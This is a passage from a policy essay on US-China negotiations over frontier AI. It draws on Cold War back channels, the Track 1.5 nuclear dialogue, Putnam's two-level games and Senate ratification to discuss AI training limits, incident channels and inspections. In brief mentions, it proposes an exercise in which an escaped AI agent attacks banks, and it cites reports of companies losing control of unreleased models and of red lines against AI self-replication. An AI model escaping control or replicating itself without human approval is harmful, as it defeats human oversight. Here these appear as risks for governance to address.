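In Beijing, Kissinger could say things about Taiwan that would have caused an uproar at home. He told Zhou that the United States did not support Taiwanese independence and would withdraw two-thirds of its forces from the island once the Vietnam War ended. Zhou replied that the prospects for diplomatic relations were hopeful. Kissinger wrote in his memoirs that he and Zhou had mentioned Taiwan only briefly in that first session, but Burr found that Taiwan takes up about nine of the 46 pages in the session's record.

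In secret talks, American and Chinese officials argued for hours about who had wanted Nixon to visit China. Winston Lord, an aide to Kissinger, recalls in ADST's *Nixon Goes to China* (2013) that neither government wanted to look like the one asking. They agreed to say that China had invited Nixon because it knew he was interested in coming. Washington and Beijing could similarly use a back channel to agree to present a proposal on frontier models as a joint one.

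The secrecy hurt relations with Japan. Washington had promised to coordinate changes in its China policy with Tokyo but gave it no warning of the trip, which the National Security Archive counts among the shocks that soured relations for years. A secret deal over AI chips could do similar damage, since Washington relies on Japan and the Netherlands to restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

It also caused trouble during Nixon's own visit in February 1972. Rogers and his Asia specialist, Marshall Green, did not see the joint communiqué until Nixon and the Chinese Politburo had approved it. According to PBS, the State Department objected that the text named all of America's defence treaty partners in Asia except Taiwan. Lord attributed most of the complaints to wounded pride, but Nixon feared that Rogers and Green would tell the press he had sold out Taiwan, so he sent Kissinger to renegotiate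 the text. The final version did not mention the treaties. Lord called the process "lousy", although he thought the communiqué was excellent.

### When secrecy weakens the agreement

According to Wanis-St. John, leaders use back channels to deal with uncertainty. They can start talking before opponents have time to organise, and without publicly giving up their preconditions. Each side can reveal what it really needs, and if the talks fail, nobody's reputation suffers.

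He argues that these advantages shrink the more back channels are used. Israel and the PLO used them for five of the six major agreements they reached on the way to their Interim Agreement of September 1995. Because the public did not know about the talks, leaders could not prepare it for the concessions. Groups left out of the talks came to expect more secret deals and mobilised against them. According to one Palestinian negotiator, the Israeli army took a harder line in the next round because it had played no part in the first Oslo talks.

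Leaders then face what Wanis-St. John calls an implementation dilemma. If they carry out the agreement, they anger the people they excluded, and if they don't, they lose the other side's trust. Negotiators may also go "channel shopping", taking a request to one channel after the other has refused it.

This evidence comes from a single conflict, in which bombings, an assassination and a change of government also did great damage. Wanis-St. John offers his conclusions as propositions for others to test. The missile talks are a partial counterexample. They too relied on a back channel, but both governments carried out the agreements, and the Senate approved the ABM Treaty 88 to 2. However, Nixon had announced the basic bargain a year before he signed, which gave the official delegations time to work on the details and Congress time to get used to the idea.

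Wanis-St. John recommends a similar sequence, in which negotiators use secrecy early and gradually reduce it while building public support. Pruitt (2008), in *Back-channel Communication in the Settlement of Conflict*, agrees that heavy use of back channels can produce flimsy agreements, and thinks leaders can avoid this by taking time to assemble a broad coalition. Washington and Beijing could each use a secret channel to find out whether the other would consider limits on training. But the companies that would have to obey those limits would need to know about them well before anyone signed.

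### What Pugwash achieved

The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. Their best-documented influence on Soviet policy concerns the nuclear test ban. In September 1962, American and Soviet scientists at a Pugwash conference in London proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake recorders to reduce the number of inspections. That December, Khrushchev offered Kennedy three of these recorders on Soviet territory. The offer did not end the dispute over inspections, but it shows that an idea from an unofficial meeting could reach a Soviet leader within three months.

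It is harder to know whether the scientists changed his mind. Soviet participants needed their government's permission to attend, so Moscow may have used the meeting to test an idea it was already considering. The same doubt applies to Rani's findings on missile defences. Pugwash clearly carried ideas between the two countries, but the evidence that it changed Soviet leaders' minds is much weaker.

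The meetings also gave governments intermediaries they could use later. In 1967, when Kissinger was a Harvard professor, he had two French scientists he knew through Pugwash carry American messages to North Vietnam. President Johnson's administration approved the messages, which turned a private contact into a back channel. The channel failed within months, but Kissinger learned from it how back channels work before he ran his own.

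### Fifteen years of nuclear talks with China

The longest American attempt to turn unofficial talks with China into official ones began in 2004. Washington knew little about Chinese nuclear thinking, and the two governments were not discussing it, so the US departments of defence and state backed a Track 1.5 dialogue that usually alternated between Beijing and Hawaii. CGSR, a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, puts the Pentagon's spending on it at about $5 million over 15 years.

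The participants were think-tank experts, retired officials, and serving officials and officers who attended in a private capacity. A round in Beijing could draw about 80 people, according to Pacific Forum's *A Realistic Way Forward for the US-China Strategic Nuclear Relationship*. The fullest account is *On the Value of Nuclear Dialogue with China* (2020), by Santoro and Gromoll, who both took part. Santoro also helped organise the talks, and the Pentagon agency that funded them sponsored the review, so the two had reasons to judge the talks favourably.

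The two sides needed three to five years to trust each other enough to go beyond their prepared talking points. They spent about as long on basic vocabulary. The Chinese participants associated "deterrence" with blackmail and heard "strategic stability" as a plan to stop China's rise. Officers from China's missile forces stayed away at first, then sat against the back wall and rarely spoke, and eventually presented papers. The Americans also began to hear Chinese participants disagree with one another, and learned more from this than from the official position.

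The dialogue left some disagreements unresolved. Chinese participants repeatedly asked the United States to acknowledge publicly that it was vulnerable to Chinese nuclear retaliation. Senior American participants replied that this was already true, but that no president could say so to voters, Congress and allies such as Japan. The dialogue made the American limit clear, but no participant had the authority to change it.

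Washington saw the unofficial talks mainly as preparation for official ones, which did not follow. In 2006 the two presidents agreed to hold official talks, but China never followed through. In 2010 the United States offered to brief Chinese officials on its new nuclear policy, but only in an official meeting, and China declined. After a friendly summit in 2013, many Chinese participants said they would recommend official talks, and the organisers were ready to draft an agenda. Beijing refused again, citing its usual objections about unequal arsenals and openness.

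The Americans suspended the dialogue in 2019, citing China's refusal to begin official talks, its failure to host the 2018 and 2019 rounds in Beijing, and the falling seniority of its delegates. The Chinese side blamed the Trump administration for poisoning the wider relationship, according to van der Horst and Niu. Both explanations could be true, since a government that sees relations getting worse has less reason to send senior delegates.

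Private experts from the two countries kept talking. Pugwash's *The Sino-US Nuclear Strategic Relationship and International Security* (2019) records a meeting of five Americans and 20 Chinese in Shanghai in December 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences (2026) has also held Track 2 talks on nuclear weapons.

These talks may have contributed to China's decision to warn Washington before it tested an intercontinental missile in September 2024. The Track 1.5 dialogue had discussed advance notice of missile launches, and American officials formally proposed it in November 2023, though China did not respond. One warning is a small result for two decades of talks, but it is useful if it prevents a false alarm.

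### Unofficial talks on AI

Unofficial talks on AI have multiplied since the official ones stalled in 2024. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, has counted 12 such dialogues between China and Western countries, according to Kimmel. The count includes talks with Western countries other than the United States, and it doesn't measure how much each dialogue achieved.

The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together leading scientists, including Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell from the West and Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin from China. They met in England in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in 2025. In Beijing they listed things that no AI system should do, such as copying or improving itself without human approval, or helping to design weapons of mass destruction. Neither government has adopted the list. Xi's language about human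 control is consistent with the list, but governments had used similar phrases before the scientists met.

The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue is closer to government. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, and John Allen, a retired American general, led it in its early years, and later participants include Colin Kahl. It has produced papers on military AI and a shared glossary. Its members had discussed military AI for five years before the November 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons, so they may have contributed to it, but no published record shows that they did.

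The best evidence suggests that officials produced that statement. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, writes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that it took more than a year to negotiate. He knew the talks well but also had an interest in making the result look hard-won. He says that the Chinese distrusted American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar wording elsewhere, so agreeing would put some distance between Beijing and Moscow. If he is right, the two governments did more bargaining than MacCarthy and Schonander suggest when they describe diplomats choosing when and where to announce a shared policy.

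Kissinger returned to this kind of work at the end of his life. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and that October he and the political scientist Graham Allison published an article urging Biden and Xi to discuss AI when they met in California. At that meeting, in November, the presidents agreed to hold official talks on AI. The article may have helped, but the White House had its own reasons to want the talks. Eric Schmidt, who wrote a book on AI with Kissinger, spoke in Shanghai in July 2025 in favour of cooperation to keep AI under human control. His visit had no obvious effect on American policy.

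In January 2024 the Financial Times revealed that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had also met privately with Chinese experts, twice in Geneva in 2023. The American and Chinese governments knew about the meetings, but the participants could not speak for either government. Contact between official safety institutes is more limited. The international network that the United States launched in November 2024 did not include China, and American government tests of DeepSeek's models did not require Chinese cooperation.

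No secret official channel on AI appears to have become public. That is weak evidence that none exists, because in 1971 even the American secretary of state did not know about Kissinger's secret channel to Beijing. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, held long, discreet meetings with China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, some of which the governments announced only afterwards. They used their January 2024 meeting to arrange the Geneva talks on AI. Officials could explore limits on frontier models in similar meetings, without creating a new channel.

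### Whether unofficial talks replace official ones

American participants in the nuclear dialogue came to suspect that it was giving Beijing an excuse to avoid official talks. After repeated American requests, the Chinese began to answer that official talks were unnecessary because the unofficial ones were going so well. China could hear American officials explain US policy without sending anyone accountable for Chinese policy. If the same happened with AI, frequent expert meetings could hide the fact that the governments were not reaching any agreement.

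Events after 2019 count against this explanation. If the unofficial dialogue had been the main obstacle, ending it should have led China to accept official talks. But official nuclear talks did not take place until November 2023, and China suspended them the following July. Worsening relations may also have delayed the talks, but China's older objections about transparency and unequal arsenals seem to have mattered more than the excuse the dialogue provided.

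Chinese experts have also pressed for official talks. By the mid-2010s several participants in the nuclear dialogue openly favoured them, although one admitted that Beijing "was not listening to us". On AI, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called in January 2026 for the official dialogue to resume, according to aisafetychina. Trump and Xi agreed to resume it four months later. The experts may have helped bring this about, or they may have sensed that their government already favoured it.

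In *Track-2 and Track-1.5 US-China Strategic Nuclear Dialogues*, Santoro argues that unofficial talks should work towards official ones and then support them. Now that the SI Dialogue is in place, AI experts can already support official talks, for example by drafting the definitions that the incident channel lacks. Kimmel wants officials to stay closer to the experts' meetings so that such work reaches them.

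Joint exercises would be a good place to start. Santoro and Gromoll found that Chinese participants spoke more freely in role-playing games than in full sessions, and Xiao Qian of Tsinghua has proposed joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. Experts could act out a scenario in which an escaped AI agent attacks banks in both countries, while the officials who will run the incident channel watch. The officials would see which messages the other side misread and could reword them before a real incident.

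## Who can speak for each country and keep a promise

Experts can write definitions and rehearse a crisis, but a binding agreement needs someone on each side who can make a promise and get the rest of the country to comply. Zartman's original definition of ripeness required such a "valid spokesman" as well as a stalemate and a way out. He later dropped the spokesman requirement because it concerns how a side is organised, not what its leaders believe. He still thinks productive negotiations need strong leaders who represent their side and can make it keep the agreement.

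### Bargaining at two tables

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) compares international negotiation to a game at two tables. At one table, a leader bargains with foreigners, and at the other, with people at home who can block the deal. Putnam calls the deals that would win approval at home a side's win-set. The two governments can reach an agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

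Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how many times a year each may inspect the other's largest data centres. China's security services would tolerate up to 12 inspections. A deal would need to allow at least 6 to win a simple majority in the US Senate, and at least 10 to win a two-thirds majority.

| What the American side needs | Fewest visits it could approve | Most visits Beijing could accept | Possible deals |
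|---|---|---|---|
| A simple majority | 6 | 12 | 6 to 12 |
| Two-thirds | 10 | 12 | 10 to 12 |
| Two-thirds, after a Chinese spying scandal | 14 | 12 | None |

The two-thirds rule helps the American negotiator at first, because he can truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything below ten inspection visits. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty had to satisfy 67 senators. But if the senators' demands rise to 14 visits, the two countries can't reach an agreement unless Beijing finds a way to accept more visits, perhaps by letting inspectors see only sealed equipment.

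Negotiators seldom know these numbers in advance. They might agree on eight visits, then see the deal fail in the Senate even though a majority supports it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the government breaks its promise for lack of support at home rather than by choice. The other government may be unable to tell whether the failure was deliberate. Putnam thinks this risk makes foreign governments warier of dealing with the United States.

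People who would lose little without an agreement are also harder to satisfy. A senator who expects the United States to win the AI race would demand more from Beijing than one who fears a catastrophe.

### Three American routes

An American president can make a binding agreement in three ways.

| Route | Who must approve | What it could bind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Almost anything, though new duties for companies would usually need a separate law | 34 senators can block it |
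| Agreement approved by Congress | The president and a majority in both houses | The government and, through the same law, companies | Opponents in the Senate can usually force a 60-vote threshold |
| Executive agreement | The president alone | The government, and companies only as far as existing law allows | The next president can easily drop it |

The 1963 hotline agreement was an executive agreement and took effect when diplomats signed it. The incident channel could work the same way, since it mainly requires officials to send and answer messages. In 1972 Nixon sent the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to the Senate but asked both houses of Congress to approve the five-year freeze on missile launchers.

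Limits on frontier models would probably need approval from Congress or the Senate. A 1961 law bars a president from committing the United States to militarily significant limits on its armed forces or armaments except by treaty or with new legislation. Lawyers could argue over whether a commercial AI model is an armament, but a president who tried to avoid the question would give opponents an easy reason to challenge the agreement.

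The Senate's rejection of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty shows that a president can negotiate a treaty and then fail to get it ratified. Bill Clinton signed the treaty in September 1996 and sent it to the Senate a year later. Jesse Helms, the Republican who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, held it up for two years. When Democrats pressed for action in autumn 1999, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within two weeks. By then opponents had quietly gathered enough votes to defeat it. Clinton asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but a few Republicans insisted on holding the vote, and the treaty failed.

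On 13 October the Senate voted 48 to 51, leaving the treaty 19 votes short. Only four Republicans supported it. Opponents doubted that compliance could be verified and worried that American warheads would become unreliable without tests. Polls had found that about four in five Americans supported the treaty, but public approval was not enough to get it ratified. China also signed in 1996 and has not ratified it. The treaty has never entered into force.

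More often, the Senate influences an agreement before voting on it. In *Politics over Promise*, Miller (1984) argues that domestic politics had limited arms control as much as anything else. In Miller's account, Kennedy settled for the partial test ban of 1963 because he could not persuade the Joint Chiefs of Staff to support a full one and thought the Senate would reject it without their support. Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a ban on multiple warheads, partly because the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs strongly opposed it.

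From 1985, the Reagan administration included a bipartisan group of senators as observers at the arms talks in Geneva, and in 1988 the Senate approved the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by 93 votes to 5. Reagan's reputation as a hawk also helped. An administration that wanted an AI treaty could invite senators to observe the talks before there is a draft treaty for them to oppose.

### Who speaks for Washington

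Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the AI talks because they grew out of trade negotiations that Trump had already assigned to him, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. He has more access to the president than the American delegates in Geneva had in 2024. But the Treasury has traditionally had little to do with AI, and Bessent's staff is small. R Street objects that the department "has no business establishing technical norms around AI safety".

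The government's largest group of specialists in testing frontier models works at CAISI, in the Commerce Department. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models, but the agreements are voluntary and CAISI cannot stop a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told the centre to pause publication of its evaluations.

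The National Security Agency has expertise in hacking, and nuclear specialists at the Energy Department have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, where those in power cannot evaluate frontier models and the people who understand them best often lack power.

Trump's executive order of June 2026 began to bring these agencies together. It asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release, and has the security agencies set a secret benchmark to determine which models qualify. The scheme is voluntary, and because it mainly concerns hacking, an agreement on biological weapons or loss of control would need a broader one.

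In October the White House added a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). Bessent leads the talks with China. He and Clayton could work well together, but Chinese officials might hesitate to share technical details with a delegation that depends on American intelligence agencies for advice.

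Trump can overrule all of these officials. In Shenzhen on 19 November he told Asian and Pacific leaders that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). Nine days earlier Bessent had said that the two countries would need to take up "new areas of risk management" as AI advanced, in remarks that *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reproduces. Trump could sign an agreement with China without accepting a global regulator, but he also rejected "anything to control and stifle SI", which seems to include a limit on training. Until Trump says otherwise, Chinese officials have good reason to doubt that Bessent could deliver such a limit.

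### Congress and the public

Senators disagree about talks with China, but not along party lines. After the May summit, Semafor asked three of them about the planned dialogue. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it and hoped for "some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to talks but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, another Democrat, doubted that China was trustworthy and expected it to steal intellectual property. Even Lankford's support for a dialogue does not mean he would vote for limits on American companies.

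In October, Hashim and Irwin thought the Democrats were increasingly likely to win both houses of Congress in the November midterm elections. Control of Congress affects which bills get a vote, but a treaty would need support from both parties either way, because it requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate and neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s.

Congress has so far struggled to pass domestic AI rules, let alone approve international ones. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The best known, the FRONTIER Act, would have required large developers to assess catastrophic risks, hire independent auditors and report serious incidents (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

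By early December there were stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two new bills, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would go furthest on releases by requiring approval for each advanced model. None of the three is law, and any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January would have to be reintroduced.

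Public concern about AI could help these bills without helping an agreement with China, because a voter can want strict rules for OpenAI and still dislike a treaty that lets Chinese inspectors near its computers. The advocacy group ARI and dozens of allies cited "rising public concern" in September when they asked Senate leaders for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). But in a Pew Research Center survey in spring 2025, 77% of American adults had an unfavourable view of China.

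### Who speaks for Beijing

In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies important treaties, but the Communist Party's leaders decide what it will approve. This makes a Chinese signature more dependable than an American one in one respect, because Xi is unlikely to make a deal and then lose the ratification vote, as Clinton did in the Senate in 1999.

Leaders in such countries also have to bargain at home, at what Putnam calls the second table, because he counts any decision needed to carry out an agreement as ratification. In 1930, for example, Japan's armed forces claimed a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Miller cites a private Soviet claim that Leonid Brezhnev had "spilled political blood" to win support for a 1974 arms accord with President Ford. Chinese officials may face similar domestic opposition over AI, although outsiders would rarely see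 it.

Several senior Chinese Communist Party leaders have responsibilities that involve AI. He Lifeng, the vice premier who leads the trade talks, oversees finance and domestic commerce. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commissions for national security and cyberspace. Ding Xuexiang is responsible for science and technology policy, and Zhang Guoqing, another vice premier, oversees industry. Asia Society thinks Xi divided the work this way so that no single official controls AI.

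Responsibility for AI is also divided among the ministries. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online content and algorithms, the industry ministry sets technical standards, and the main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, guides investment in data centres. The two security ministries deal with cybercrime and espionage, and the armed forces watch commercial AI through their own channels. The foreign ministry represents China at international meetings but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the others. He Lifeng has more influence, but the military and security services don't answer to him either.

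The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025, seems a natural partner for CAISI, but it is a network and doesn't test models itself, although some of its members do. Its members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a Tsinghua University institute. The US government has also put the Beijing academy on a trade blacklist, which would make joint work awkward.

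| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | The Treasury | He Lifeng's trade team |
| Testing frontier models | CAISI, the NSA and the Energy Department | Several laboratories, with no clear lead |
| Stopping a release | No general legal power, though the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | The Cyberspace Administration, for public services |
| Overseeing military AI | The Defense Department | The Central Military Commission |

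China has an official list of risks in the second version of its AI safety framework, which its cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025. The framework covers loss of control and misuse for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and grades risks by severity. But Beijing lacks an office with both the skill to decide that a model has crossed a risk threshold and the authority to act on that decision. Asia Society hopes the dialogue will push China to give a few of the association's members that role. Beijing could also name one laboratory as CAISI's counterpart without waiting for a larger reorganisation.

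### Promising what companies will do

When the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missiles, each government controlled its own. Private companies build most frontier models, so a government that agrees to limit them is making a promise about what those companies will do. International law allows this, and many treaties oblige a state to regulate its citizens and companies, but the state must have the power to do so at home.

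The Chemical Weapons Convention is a useful precedent because it lets international inspectors into private chemical plants. The US Senate approved it in April 1997, after American chemical companies helped work out the inspection rules and lobbied for the treaty. But Congress did not pass the law applying those rules to companies until October 1998. Inspections of American industry began only in 2000, so the United States did not fully carry out the treaty for its first three years as a member.

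American officials already have some power over AI companies, as the Commerce Department showed when it restricted foreign access to Anthropic's models. But export controls cover what leaves the country or reaches foreigners. They don't limit how much computing an American company uses to train a model at home. A president might try to limit training under emergency powers. In 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court made him give them back because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

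Dodge and Hochberg expect American courts to make the United States obey an AI agreement. If no law backs the agreement, the courts might instead stop the government from enforcing it. Voluntary commitments do not solve this problem, since they reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to", as ARI and its allies put it in their letter.

Companies also help write the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the bill as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it could make dangerous models legally harder to stop. Yet Anthropic's chief executive had signed the July statement calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Negotiators should therefore ask companies which specific limits they would accept, rather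 than infer this from their general support for safety.

Beijing has more direct control over its companies. Developers must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering a large language model to the public, so officials can delay or refuse a release. But the system developed from efforts to control information, and an official who checks whether a chatbot criticises the party may not notice that it can plan a cyberattack. Officials also learn little from registration about models that a laboratory uses only internally.

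Washington has more reason to worry about Beijing's willingness to enforce a limit than about its ability to do so, while Beijing has to worry about both with the United States. A Chinese negotiator might believe that Bessent was sincere and still ask to see the law that would make OpenAI comply.

### Whether domestic rules have to come first

Starting with domestic rules helps because a government that already audits its laboratories knows what it can promise and has less to change when it signs. Incident reporting in particular depends on domestic rules, because officials can't warn another government about an accident that a company has kept to itself. ARI and its allies complain that AI companies have not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. Washington could set up the incident channel immediately, but without a federal law requiring developers to report accidents,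 it would have to rely on companies to volunteer the information.

Limits on training are different, because each country refuses them on the grounds that the other might not follow, so an international deal can make a domestic rule possible. Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and President Carter promised to let American oil prices rise to world levels. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy but could not get it adopted. Foreign pressure strengthened these minorities, who could also point to the concessions other countries made in return. Carter kept his promise, although the change was unpopular and he did not decide on it until the following April.

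Something similar could happen with AI. A Chinese promise to accept the same limit, with inspections, would weaken Trump's argument that slowing down helps China catch up. It would also help the officials and members of Congress who already want rules. Chinese scientists who favour red lines could use an American promise in the same way.

Congress could also pass a limit on training that would take effect only when the president certified that China had adopted a matching limit and was admitting inspectors. American companies would know the rules in advance, Beijing could see that the American promise was backed by law, and neither country would have to go first. But a president who disliked the limit could block it by refusing to certify.

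The two governments therefore don't need complete domestic systems before they start to negotiate. Before signing an agreement on incidents, they should require their companies to report incidents. Before signing one on training, they need a realistic plan for passing the necessary rules, which both countries could bring into force at the same time.

### If the deal rests on Trump and Xi

In November 2025 Bessent said he felt "very good about" the relationship between Trump and Xi, Bloomberg Government reported in *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025). That relationship has been useful, since the two leaders revived the AI talks in May 2026 and kept them going through disputes over chips. Like Reagan in 1988, Trump may also be able to win over Republicans who would reject the same agreement from a Democrat.

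But a relationship between leaders lasts only while both are in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. The Geneva channel that Biden and Xi created did not survive the last change of president. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the channel's reliance on diplomats and White House staff. No agency with its own technical experts and authority had a stake in keeping it going.

The accord for which Brezhnev said he had sacrificed so much ran into the same difficulty. He and Ford agreed on the outline of a new missile treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974, but Ford lost the 1976 election, and in March 1977 Carter proposed much deeper cuts. The Soviet government rejected them, and the two sides did not sign the treaty, SALT II, until June 1979. Carter then could not get it through the Senate because of domestic opposition, and he shelved it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.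 Both countries still kept roughly to its limits until 1986 because each found them useful.

Approval by Congress would make an AI agreement harder to abandon, though not impossible. George W. Bush withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty without asking the Senate, which had approved it almost unanimously. In 2023, Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law. It could add a similar clause to an AI agreement, although no court has ruled on whether Congress can bind a president this way.

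Permanent staff may do as much as legal clauses to sustain an agreement. In 1972 Washington and Moscow set up a Standing Consultative Commission to handle complaints about the missile agreements. It normally met twice a year, and kept meeting after Nixon resigned and after relations worsened in the late 1970s. The SI Dialogue has no comparable body. If CAISI and a designated Chinese laboratory held regular meetings under a mandate from both leaders, some of the people who understood an agreement would still be in their jobs after those leaders left office.
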